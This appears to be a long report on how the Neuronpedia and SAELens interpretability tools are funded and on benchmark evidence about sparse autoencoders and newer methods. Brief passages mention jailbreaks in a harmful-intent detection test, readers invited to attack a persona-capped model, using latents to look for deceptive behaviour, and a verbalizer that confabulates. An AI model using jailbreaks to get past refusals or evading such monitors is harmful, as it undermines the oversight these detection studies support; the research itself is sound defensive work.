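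The announcement also lists $20,000 in brackets next to Decode's total. This is almost certainly a Speculation Grant, an advance the fund pays while it is still considering applications. For seven organisations the bracketed figure is larger than the final recommendation, and the differences add up to $847,000, which matches the $0.85 million the fund says it paid in Speculation Grants beyond its recommendations. The $20,000 would then be part of Decode's $133,000, so adding the two would count it twice.

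The recommenders apparently thought Decode could use more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) simulates the grants the fund would have made with a larger budget. A project under Ashgro, probably Decode Research judging by its place in the alphabetical list, would have received another $90,000 with an extra $5 million in the budget, or another $130,000 with an extra $10 million. The first $5 million would have raised the round's total by about a quarter and Decode's grant by two thirds. These figures are suggestions to other donors, and there is no sign of whether anyone followed them.

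The *Gemma Scope* grant was different because it paid for one job. Decode applied for the cost of generating 40 million dashboards and their labels, and expected to spend all of it on computing. At EleutherAI's 2024 price for GPT-4o mini, $160 per million latents, the labels would have cost about $6,400, plus GPU time for the dashboards. Nanda suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it, but Manifund's list of his donations includes no payment for it. He may have paid another way, or someone else may have covered it.

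Donors can easily check the results of a grant like this by looking for the dashboards on the site. But Decode expected only to break even, so the grant paid nothing towards the engineers' time or the cost of storing the dashboards afterwards.

### What Ashgro does

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 announcement lists Ashgro as the receiving charity and "General support of Decode Research" as the purpose. Ashgro is a public charity, and donor-advised funds and private foundations often require recipients to be public charities.

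Under Ashgro's usual arrangement, known as Model A, a project legally becomes part of the charity and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee, according to Ashgro's *FAQs*. Lin is therefore probably an Ashgro employee, and Ashgro probably owns Neuronpedia's domain name and servers, at least on paper. Decode could have negotiated something else, since Ashgro says only that it "generally" works this way.

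Besides the accounts and tax filings, Ashgro handles legal work and gives each project a web page showing how much money it has left. It typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size, complexity and number of employees. On the $133,000 grant, this would be $6,650 to $13,300. *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* reports that Convergence, another sponsor of AI safety projects, charges about 7% of spending and wants projects to spend at least $100,000 a year. Ashgro's fee looks ordinary by comparison, and is probably much cheaper than hiring an accountant and a lawyer.

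Sponsorship also rules out equity investment, because a project inside a charity has no shares to sell. In 2023 Lin told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that he was open to "investment for equity", though he doubted that an AI safety game would beat the stock market. He could still start a separate company, but the part of Neuronpedia that belongs to Ashgro would have to stay in charitable use or be sold at a fair price.

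### Why free tools are hard to fund

In the same forum post, Lin wrote that the three-month grant was about to run out and that he had spent his own money on servers and other bills. He wanted to keep working on Neuronpedia full-time, and he asked readers to recommend him for a grant.

Keeping a model loaded on a server costs money even when nobody is using it. Clarke and colleagues budgeted $1.19 an hour to rent an A100 GPU. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B barely fit on two of the larger, 80-gigabyte A100s, so at that price, keeping the model loaded for a year costs about $21,000. Other providers may charge more, and interp-engine may have changed how many GPUs Neuronpedia needs, but the cost will be of this order of magnitude.

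A researcher who asks for a few hundred GPU-hours to write a paper is asking for much less than someone who wants to keep one model available to everybody. Goodfire's six-hour run on Kimi K2 Thinking used 480 GPU-hours, while two GPUs left on for a year use 17,520, more than 36 times as many. Goodfire's GPUs were probably faster and more expensive than A100s, so the difference in cost is probably smaller than that, but it is still large.

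Salaries cost more than servers. The Long-Term Future Fund's one-year grants to individual researchers in this period were often around $80,000. If Decode had spent the largest published grant, $133,000, on one such salary and Ashgro's fee, it would have had $40,000 to $46,000 left before payroll taxes. That would keep Llama 3.3 70B loaded for about two years, with nothing left for the other models.

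Charging every user would drive away the people the site helps most, since many users are students and independent researchers. Charging only the heaviest users would do less harm. Lin could ask well-funded researchers who request higher limits to cover their costs, but someone would then have to handle contracts and invoices, and a company that can pay would often rather run Neuronpedia's open code on its own machines.

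The benefit of the tools also appears mostly in other people's work. If a researcher saves two weeks by loading an SAE from SAELens's registry, the result is her own paper, which may cite the library. The people assessing her next grant will see that paper, but those assessing Decode's have to estimate how many such papers would otherwise have come out later or not at all, which is the difficulty Habryka described. Stars, API calls and citations help a little, but they don't measure what users would have done without the tools.

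TransformerLens, which SAELens uses to read activations from many models, has had the same trouble. Much research relies on it, but its maintainer has had to raise even small amounts in instalments. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* (2025) asked for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months while he finished a new version, and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. Nanda gave $13,000, enough for both. The full goal of $30,000 would have paid for Meyer to manage the library for the rest of the year.

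A funder's own finances can matter as much as the quality of the project. Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund's bar for grants peaked around September 2023 partly because the fund was short of cash. The fund is now closing, and EA Funds, which runs it, has announced a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starting with about $1 million. The new fund expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to spend it. If that is right, Decode Research would be in a good position, since it already has working products and a charity to receive the money. But the new fund plans to back early-stage projects, and a three-year-old website that needs money for servers may not qualify.

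### Other ways to pay for interpretability tools

The alternatives differ in what they pay for and in what the funder expects to get back.

Public research money pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric, the service behind NNsight. A government grant can pay for a shared cluster large enough to run big open models for researchers at many universities, which philanthropists rarely fund. The project has to win a competition, keep to its plan and report on its progress, and it usually has to be based at a university. These conditions suit a service with a stable purpose better than they suit Neuronpedia, which changed its purpose completely when Lin dropped the game and often replaces its tools. A multi-year plan written in 2023 would be out of date now, because it would have described a website for labelling neurons.

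Like Decode, EleutherAI has had philanthropic support for its interpretability research, but it is a research group that also produces software. Its funders get papers as well as tools, and papers are easier to judge. Some of this funding also benefits Neuronpedia, since its labelling server runs on EleutherAI's Delphi. Decode's budget understates what Neuronpedia costs, because other grants pay for some of its parts.

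Venture capital pays for Goodfire. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, says the company wants to let people understand, edit and debug AI models, and already works with the Arc Institute on a model of DNA. He predicts that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028. Investors' money can pay for a larger team and for experiments such as the one on Kimi K2 Thinking. But investors want a return, so Goodfire needs a product that customers will pay for and has a reason to keep its most valuable tools to itself. It has still given some things away, including the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia.

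A group can also start with grants and take investment later. Apollo Research, which contributed SAEs to Neuronpedia, received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, then $335,000 from Manifund's regrantors in late 2023. Manifund estimates in *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that Apollo then raised about $20 million in 2026 for a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a social purpose. Apollo had a service to sell, since AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had it test their models before release. Decode could perhaps sell private versions of Neuronpedia to companies that want to inspect their own models, but the MIT licence lets them build their own without paying Decode.

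AI companies can also have their own people write the tools. According to Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing*, Hanna and Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer as Anthropic fellows, mentored by two Anthropic researchers, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. This is probably the fastest way to turn a new method into usable software, because the developers can work directly with its inventors. The company asks nothing of the users, but it decides which tools to build and when to stop. Hanna has chosen to keep developing the library since its release, though the public was not promised this.

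Among these, grants fit a free public website best, but they are the least dependable. Most of Decode's known funders belong to the same AI safety community, and many read the same research and ask the same advisers. The Long-Term Future Fund partly lost interest in interpretability in 2024. If Decode's funders lost interest at the same time, Decode would have trouble replacing them.

### Whether Anthropic's support shapes the site

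Anthropic supports Neuronpedia and supplies much of the work it displays. Someone might worry that Decode favors a funder's research or avoids publishing things that would embarrass the funder.

The front page gives some grounds for the first worry. Five of its nine featured releases in October 2026 came from Anthropic or its fellows: the Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders, HeadVis (a tool for studying attention), the Assistant Axis and Circuit Tracer. Only six of the site's 35 releases came from Anthropic or its fellows, so their share of featured releases is about three times their share of all releases.

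Anthropic's work may be featured for reasons other than money. Anthropic publishes some of the best-known research in the field, most of the featured items are recent, and visitors probably come looking for them. Google DeepMind has two featured releases and 18 of the 40 models on the front page, although the page doesn't name it among the supporters. That would be hard to explain if money decided who appeared on the site. None of the 40 models is Anthropic's, because Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights.

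Neuronpedia announced its first collaboration with Anthropic in June 2025, but it hasn't said when Anthropic began to support it, so the dates don't help much in judging whether the money influenced its choice of projects. It might have if it came before the collaboration, but if it came later, Anthropic may simply have been helping to fund a site that had already proved useful to it.

On the second worry, the record is fairly good. Neuronpedia hosts AxBench, which reports poor results for sparse autoencoders, a method that Anthropic did more than almost anyone to popularise. It also displays work from OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. But a funder would be most likely to influence which projects Decode turned down or never got round to, and visitors can't see those.

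The clearest sign of a lab's influence involves Google but no Google money. When Decode applied to Manifund for the *Gemma Scope* dashboards, Lin left out details because he was "semi-concerned" that Google DeepMind might not want them revealed. A donor, Austin Chen of Manifund, remarked that the application was a bit sparse and asked Decode to link the finished data. Lin replied that *Gemma Scope* was already public, so secrecy was pointless, and added the details. Nothing in his comments shows that Google had asked him to withhold them.

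This suggests that labs influence Neuronpedia more through the work they contribute than through their funding. Anthropic could spare researchers to help Decode implement circuit tracing, but a graduate student with an equally good method can't offer that help. More money from neutral funders would lessen the problem if Decode spent it on engineers who could add work from people without a lab's support. Refusing Anthropic's money wouldn't lessen it, because Anthropic would still have researchers to explain its methods to Decode.

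## What tests of sparse autoencoders have found

A researcher who wants to detect legal language in a text, or to make a model write about law, can train a probe on labelled examples or ask the model instead of using an SAE. The most informative tests of SAEs compare them with alternatives like these. Three sets of results appeared between January and March 2025, and SAEs performed poorly in all of them.

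### Detecting known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could detect concepts in text or steer a model towards them, using sets of 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for *Gemma Scope* latents. For each concept, the researchers generated 144 short training examples, half of which expressed it, for less than a cent. The test set also included examples that didn't express the concept but used a related word in another sense.

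One of the simplest methods is difference in means. It averages the model's activations on the passages with the concept and subtracts the average on the others:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Suppose the activations average (4, 2) on legal passages and (1, 2) on the rest. The difference, w = (3, 0), is the legal direction from the French contract example. To score a new token, the method rescales w to length one and takes its dot product with the token's activation.

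The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The detection score is AUROC, the probability that a method scores a passage with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
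| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE, latent chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

Every concept came from the label of one of the SAE's own latents, which should have given the SAE an advantage. But the labeled latent often detected its concept poorly. When Wu and colleagues used the training passages to pick the latent that best separated the two groups, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE usually had a fairly good detector, but it was not the latent with the matching label. Wu and colleagues partly blame Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which they found too focused on single tokens.

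Even with the better latent, the SAE only matched a classifier that counts words and doesn't use the language model. The language model that wrote the passages probably used telltale vocabulary, so the test is weak evidence about concepts that are hard to recognise from the words alone.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 more varied datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They built each SAE probe in four steps:

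1. They ran Gemma 2 9B on the text and passed the last token's activation through an SAE.
2. For each latent, they compared its average value on positive and negative examples.
3. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference.
4. They trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those latents.

Trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data will overstate how good SAEs are. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task using validation data, then measured it on separate test data. They first chose among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and then repeated the process with SAE probes added. When data were plentiful and balanced, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. A method can do best on validation data by luck, so adding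 options that are no better on average can lower test performance.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes brought no average gain on poor training data, whether they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs might be expected to do better with such data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns.

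On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to spot the phrase "living room" in sentences in a different language from the training sentences. The SAE probe relied on eight latents, one with a description about living rooms and another with a description about scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model rank the latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and dropping the irrelevant ones raised the AUROC by 0.024. Readable latents helped to find the fault here, an advantage a plain probe lacks.

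Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted SAEs to succeed, wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results had "initially tricked" them several times, but the improvement disappeared each time they tried harder to find a good baseline.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a safety task. In the March 2025 post *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts unlike those in the training data. According to a reader's notes on the post, these unfamiliar prompts used new jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals), and ordinary probes handled them almost perfectly. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment". Team members Senthooran Rajamanoharan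 and Neel Nanda had also worked on Kantamneni's study, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

SAE probes probably do worse than plain probes partly because SAEs discard information. A plain probe uses the whole activation, while the Gemma SAE described earlier leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. Kantamneni's results fit this explanation, since SAE probes improved when the SAE allowed more active latents and when the probe could use more of them.

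### Steering

SAEs lost by more on steering. In AxBench, a model answers an ordinary instruction while the method pushes it towards a concept. Another language model then gives the reply 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: how well it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 on the three qualities give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. A reply with no zeros scores at least 1, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of its replies scored zero on at least one quality. Prompting averaged 0.894, so as few as 11% of its replies may have had a zero.

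Good detectors don't necessarily steer well. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the SAE. Using the training passages to choose the SAE's latent improved detection a lot but made steering slightly worse.

Prompting has an advantage over steering because developers trained these models to follow instructions, so asking is the better way to get text about baseball. Steering is more useful for finding out what a latent does. For that purpose, whether the latent has the effect its label implies matters more than how steering compares with prompting.

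Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on Neuronpedia's labels. They replaced those labels with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They ran posts from 11 of the forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for latents that fired often on posts with a given tag and seldom on others. They also used a score from Arad and colleagues' work on steering to check for signs that a latent influenced the output. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs and tried 20 steering strengths for each.

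With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but still lower than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as AxBench's. Their method also closed most of the gap between SAEs and prompting in how well the replies included the concept. So at least some latents have the effect that a good label describes.

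Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA somewhat favors SAEs. They chose the most promising latents, while AxBench sampled its concepts, so they measured an SAE's best performance rather than a typical latent's. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench, where the concepts were different and often harder to understand. Prompting improved with the simpler tags too, and LoRA might have as well. They write in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but in the abstract they claim only that SAEs come close to LoRA. They describe steering as "*controlled* damage" and think it is less useful in products than in research.

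### SAEBench and the trouble with reconstruction

AxBench and Kantamneni's study compare SAEs with other methods. Researchers who design SAEs also need to compare them with each other, and for a long time they mostly asked which type reconstructed activations best at a given number of active latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a wider set of eight tests. Lin, Tigges and Bloom, all then listed at Decode Research, were among the lead authors, and Neuronpedia hosts the results. The tests fall into four groups:

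- Concept detection measures how well a few latents can classify text by topic or sentiment, and how much absorption the SAE shows.
- Interpretability measures whether a language model can label a latent and then use the label to predict where it fires.
- Reconstruction measures the loss recovered.
- Disentanglement measures whether changing the latents for one concept leaves others alone. In one test, called RAVEL, the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French.

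Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. On Gemma, with 40 to 200 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests, although they reconstructed activations worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to label, but most types separated concepts less cleanly as they got wider, with Matryoshka SAEs the main exception.

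An SAE can reconstruct activations well without helping anyone interpret the model. With unlimited latents, for example, it could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, but nobody would learn anything from such a lookup table. Absorption is a milder form of the same problem, since it doesn't make reconstruction worse. Karvonen and colleagues think that wide SAEs split concepts into too many pieces, and that the nested levels of a Matryoshka SAE prevent this.

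Some of SAEBench's tests are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who co-wrote the benchmark, audited six of its metrics by running each one five times on the same SAE and changing only the random seed. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents for one concept, such as a profession, and checks that only the probe for that concept gets worse. With 50 latents removed, its score averaged 0.094, but two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. For a probing metric based on Kantamneni's 113 datasets, which averaged 0.800, a difference of 0.008 was enough.

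The other metric with problems, Spurious Correlation Removal, tests whether removing a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when it should be judging profession. With 500 latents removed, scores on both metrics got worse as the SAEs trained, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On synthetic data, where Chanin could build a perfect SAE from the true features, the perfect SAE scored lower on Spurious Correlation Removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. He advises against using either metric.

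This removes two of the five tests on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. Of the other three, topic probing and RAVEL held up better in Chanin's audit, which didn't cover absorption. The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025, but they still have some advantage.

Small improvements are harder to establish. Chanin trained four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and the variants differed clearly on only seven of 34 measurements, four of which were ordinary reconstruction measures. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best with each training seed, so a researcher who ran the tests once could easily pick a design by luck.

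### Tests with known answers

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, invented their own. Their benchmark is an extension of SAELens that generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Each activation takes four steps:

1. The generator decides which features fire. The commonest fire on up to 40% of samples and the rarest on about 0.05%, with 34 active on average.
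2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees. A child feature can fire only if its parent does, as with "golden retriever" and "dog", and siblings never fire together.
3. It draws a strength c_i for each active feature.
4. It adds up the directions, weighted by their strengths, and a constant: x = Σ c_i d_i + b.

The SAE sees only x. It has 4,096 latents, since SAEs for real models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. After training, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the true feature it most resembles and check whether the two fire together. They summarise the result as

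F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the latent's firings that are correct and R is the share of the feature's firings that it catches. They also measure how closely the learned directions line up with the true ones.

The five SAE types did as follows:

- Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, with an F1 of about 0.88, but reconstructed poorly.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs came out nearly the same as each other, with middling results on both.
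- Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but recovered features poorly.
- Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty did poorly on every measure when the family trees were deeper, but matched the true directions best when firing strengths varied a lot.

Logistic regression probes, trained on the same activations with correct labels, reached an F1 of 0.974. About 2 in 100 of their firings are false, and they miss about 3 in 100 of the feature's occurrences. If a latent has an F1 of 0.88 with equal precision and recall, about 12 in 100 of its firings are false, and it misses about 12 in 100 occurrences.

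The synthetic features are directions that add together, just as SAEs assume. A real model may represent some things in other ways, but that can't explain the errors here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the fault is in the SAEs and how researchers train them. They see this as a reason to improve SAEs, but it also means the gap in detection persists even when conditions favour SAEs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a matching pursuit SAE can reconstruct well because its latents fit accidental overlaps between features. When they put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the features' directions overlapped more, the SAE's reconstructions improved but its recovery of features got worse. They suspect that this is also why more elaborate encoders have rarely beaten the simple ones.

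A second study using synthetic data had less favorable results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true features in the paper's own synthetic data, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. Of the same four types on SynthSAEBench, TopK did best, with an average similarity of 0.825 between true and learned features when it had 100 active latents, and Matryoshka SAEs did worst, at 0.375.

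This contradicts Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's ranking, in which Matryoshka came first, though they didn't test plain TopK. The training settings may explain much of the difference. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their other experiment and used 20 or 100 active latents, while the benchmark's data has 34 active features on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 15 to 45 active latents and changed how they revived dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs, which otherwise had many dead latents. A careful user can probably get good results from a Matryoshka SAE, but choosing that type doesn't guarantee them.

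Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with half of the network, either the encoder or the decoder, frozen at random values. By Chanin's account, these baselines matched fully trained SAEs on automatic labelling, topic probing and editing the model's behaviour. This seriously weakens good scores on these tests as evidence that an SAE found the model's own features. Trained SAEs may still contain something real, since even a partly random network can learn to respond to real patterns. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training three frozen baselines alongside any new type of SAE.

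### Discovery and control

The most common defence of SAEs is that these tests measure the wrong thing. Every method that beat them at detection or steering starts from a known concept. A researcher can't train a probe for a concept she hasn't thought of, but an SAE produces thousands of candidates without starting from a known concept. Wu and colleagues accept this point and suggest that researchers could use an SAE to find concepts and a supervised method to act on them.

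Some evidence supports this view. Kantamneni and colleagues list a few earlier successes, including one in which researchers used SAE latents to find and remove a bias in a classifier, and another in which they found undesirable features in a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer. But each involved a single example, and not all had strong baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs on a task closer to discovery, finding mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in datasets. The SAEs found some, but simple methods without an SAE then gave similar results.

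Anthropic still uses SAEs for discovery. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that latents related to panic and anxiety were active when the model went back and forth between two answers to a maths problem. Nobody had to train a panic detector beforehand. Like any finding based on latents, this one depends on their labels being correct.

Google DeepMind also continued to release SAEs, publishing *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025, nine months after it lowered the priority of SAE research. All six people who wrote the technical paper had also signed the earlier post. The two decisions are compatible, because the team had set aside fundamental research on SAEs, while the release applied existing designs, including Matryoshka training, to new models for others to explore. The release isn't evidence that SAEs have become better at detecting harmful intent.

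An SAE that misses most of a model's features also can't provide a full inventory of them. Chanin cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that SAEs trained in the same way from different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. If a researcher looks for deceptive behaviour and finds a suspicious latent, she can check it by other means. If she finds none, she has learned very little, because another SAE might have had one.

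Better SAEs may improve these results. AxBench and Kantamneni's study used *Gemma Scope* SAEs from 2024, and neither tested a Matryoshka SAE. Repeating both studies on *Gemma Scope 2*, with better labels, would test current SAEs more fairly. Detection would probably remain the hardest task for SAEs, since probes also beat Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data.

Circuit tracing depends on discovery too. A researcher tracing how a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin" could train a probe for "Texas" only if she had already guessed that step. Transcoders find the step without that guess, and experiments that swapped Texas for California support the result. None of the benchmarks above measures how well circuit tracing works, and it has been compared with strong alternatives less than steering or detection has. Neurons could become a competitive alternative to transcoders if Cammarata is right that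 most have one main meaning.

| Task | SAEs and their relatives against the alternatives | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown features | Probably lead | They need no list of concepts, but they miss many features, and partly random SAEs do as well on several tests |
| Detecting known concepts | Lose | Probes did better in Smith and colleagues' test, and reached an F1 of 0.974 against 0.88 on synthetic data |
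| Steering | Lose to prompting, roughly tie with LoRA | The tie needs carefully selected latents and simple concepts |
| Circuit tracing | Lead, with few tested rivals | Transcoders reveal intermediate steps, but part of each graph remains unexplained |

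## How much of Neuronpedia and SAELens depends on sparse autoencoders

SAELens depends almost entirely on sparse autoencoders. Most of Neuronpedia's stored data also depends on them, but about half of the releases it added in 2026 do not.

### Counting releases and blog posts

Neuronpedia's front page listed 35 releases in October 2026. The count below sorts them by main content. A release counts under SAEs if it consists mostly of SAE latents or tests of SAEs, even if it also has transcoders, as the two *Gemma Scope* releases do. Releases built on transcoders, including the one with OpenMOSS's sparse attention, have their own row. Both groups are "sparse dictionaries" because they describe activations with a few entries from a large learned set.

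The front page gives no dates, so the dates come from the original papers, the newsletters and the model pages. For example, Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-8B* page dates Karvonen's SAEs to April 2026, and its *Olmo-3-1025-7B* page dates one of Chanin's to May. Chanin's SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B is counted as 2026 because it is listed between two releases from that April, and the list seems to run from newest to oldest.

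| Method | Up to 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| Transcoders and sparse attention | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Borderline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No sparse dictionary | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| All releases | 21 | 14 | 35 |

Sparse dictionaries fell from 90% of releases up to 2025 (19 of 21) to 57% in 2026 (8 of 14). These counts leave out Temporal Feature Analysis, a borderline case, which separates the part of an activation that comes from its context from the part that is new at that token. *Gemma Scope 2* could count toward either year, since Google published it in December 2025 and Neuronpedia was still uploading it a month later. Moving it to 2026 raises that year's share only to 60%.

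The front page overrepresents the newer methods. It features four of the six releases from 2026 that need no dictionary but none of the seven SAE releases, all of which had also appeared by early June.

Neuronpedia's 13 blog posts between March 2025 and November 2026 show the same change if each is classified by the first subject in its title, or in its subtitle where the title is too general. In 2025, four of the five posts led with SAEs or circuit tracing, and the fifth announced the open-source release. Of the eight posts in 2026, six led with a method that needs no SAE, one with circuit tracing and one with interp-engine. But every post from January to July 2026 also included news about SAEs or SAELens further down.

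### The Assistant Axis and natural language autoencoders

As discussed in the previous section, the best remaining argument for SAEs is that they can discover concepts without being given a list in advance. The newer methods are therefore the greatest threat to SAEs when they can also find something nobody was looking for.

In January 2026, Neuronpedia added the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks a chatbot's drift from its usual persona. A single direction can be found by comparing activations, as in the difference-in-means method, without a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Neuronpedia's demonstration shows replies from Llama 3.3 70B side by side, with and without a cap on activations along the axis. Chanin and colleagues invited readers to attack the capped model and admitted it was "not unbreakable".

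The Drift Calibrator from the MIT Media Lab seems to be of the same type. It is probably based on *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which introduces a chat interface that shows users how strongly a model expresses various behavioural traits as the conversation goes on.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) compete with SAEs on discovery. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is text instead of a list of latents. The verbalizer produces the text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training favours text that allows a close reconstruction. The output is already in words, so nobody has to label it.

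The verbalizer's known fault is that it confabulates, or writes things that are false. This could survive training. Suppose the activation comes from a French contract, and the verbalizer writes "a French lease for a flat in Lyon". If "French" and "lease" are enough for the reconstructor to get close to the activation, the imaginary flat adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error. SAEs have a similar problem, since accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful latents, but a false sentence is more persuasive than a vague label.

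When Lin and Chanin launched the tool in May 2026, they warned prominently about confabulation and asked outsiders to contribute evaluations that are hard to game. They had also added a function, at Bloom's request, that lets users edit the model's reply before asking for an explanation. As a rough check, a user can change "cat" to "dog" in the reply and see whether the explanation still describes cats, which would indicate a problem.

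At launch the site had NLAs, trained by Anthropic, for only one layer each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Volunteers have since made smaller ones. According to Lin and Chanin, Caleb DeLeeuw trained several versions for Gemma 4 E2B on a consumer graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. Neuronpedia reported in July that Andy Xu's NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was surprisingly workable for simple concepts, but that the team couldn't use it to see the model planning a line of poetry.

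### HeadVis and its partial need for a dictionary

HeadVis is Anthropic's tool for studying attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens each token takes information from. Neuronpedia added it in June 2026, with more than 36,000 dashboards across 37 models. Each dashboard shows which tokens a head attends to in sample texts and gives summary scores. One score identifies induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to what followed last time. In Lin and Chanin's example, a head in Qwen 3.5 0.8B attends to the previous mention of a beetle's Latin name to predict the name's next piece.

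None of these displays needs an SAE, but their usefulness is limited. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One early-layer head was easy to interpret from tokens alone and had three unrelated jobs: linking the two halves of a year such as 1776, linking the pieces of a long word, and linking each line break to the previous one.

Heads in the middle layers were harder to interpret. One attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which looks arbitrary. To explain it, Luger and colleagues broke the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The strongest pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of one line with a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was matching rhymes. The features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with 10 million features. Without sparse dictionaries, HeadVis would still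 show where a head attends, but researchers would often have trouble explaining why.

Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in the same prompt and found that the early-layer head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the dictionary features had revealed this limit.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the most direct competitor to SAEs. It turns an activation in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words the model is inclined to output, immediately or later in the text.

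An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix W_U, as Neuronpedia's dashboards do with a latent's direction to find the tokens it promotes. This assumes that a middle layer represents things in the same way as the last one. The J-lens first translates the activation into the last layer's terms. In the notation of *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), the translation for layer ℓ is the matrix

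J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. Each entry gives the effect of a tiny change in the first on the second, averaged over many prompts and token positions. The lens then computes

lens(h) = softmax(W_U N(J_ℓ h))

where N is the model's final rescaling step and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

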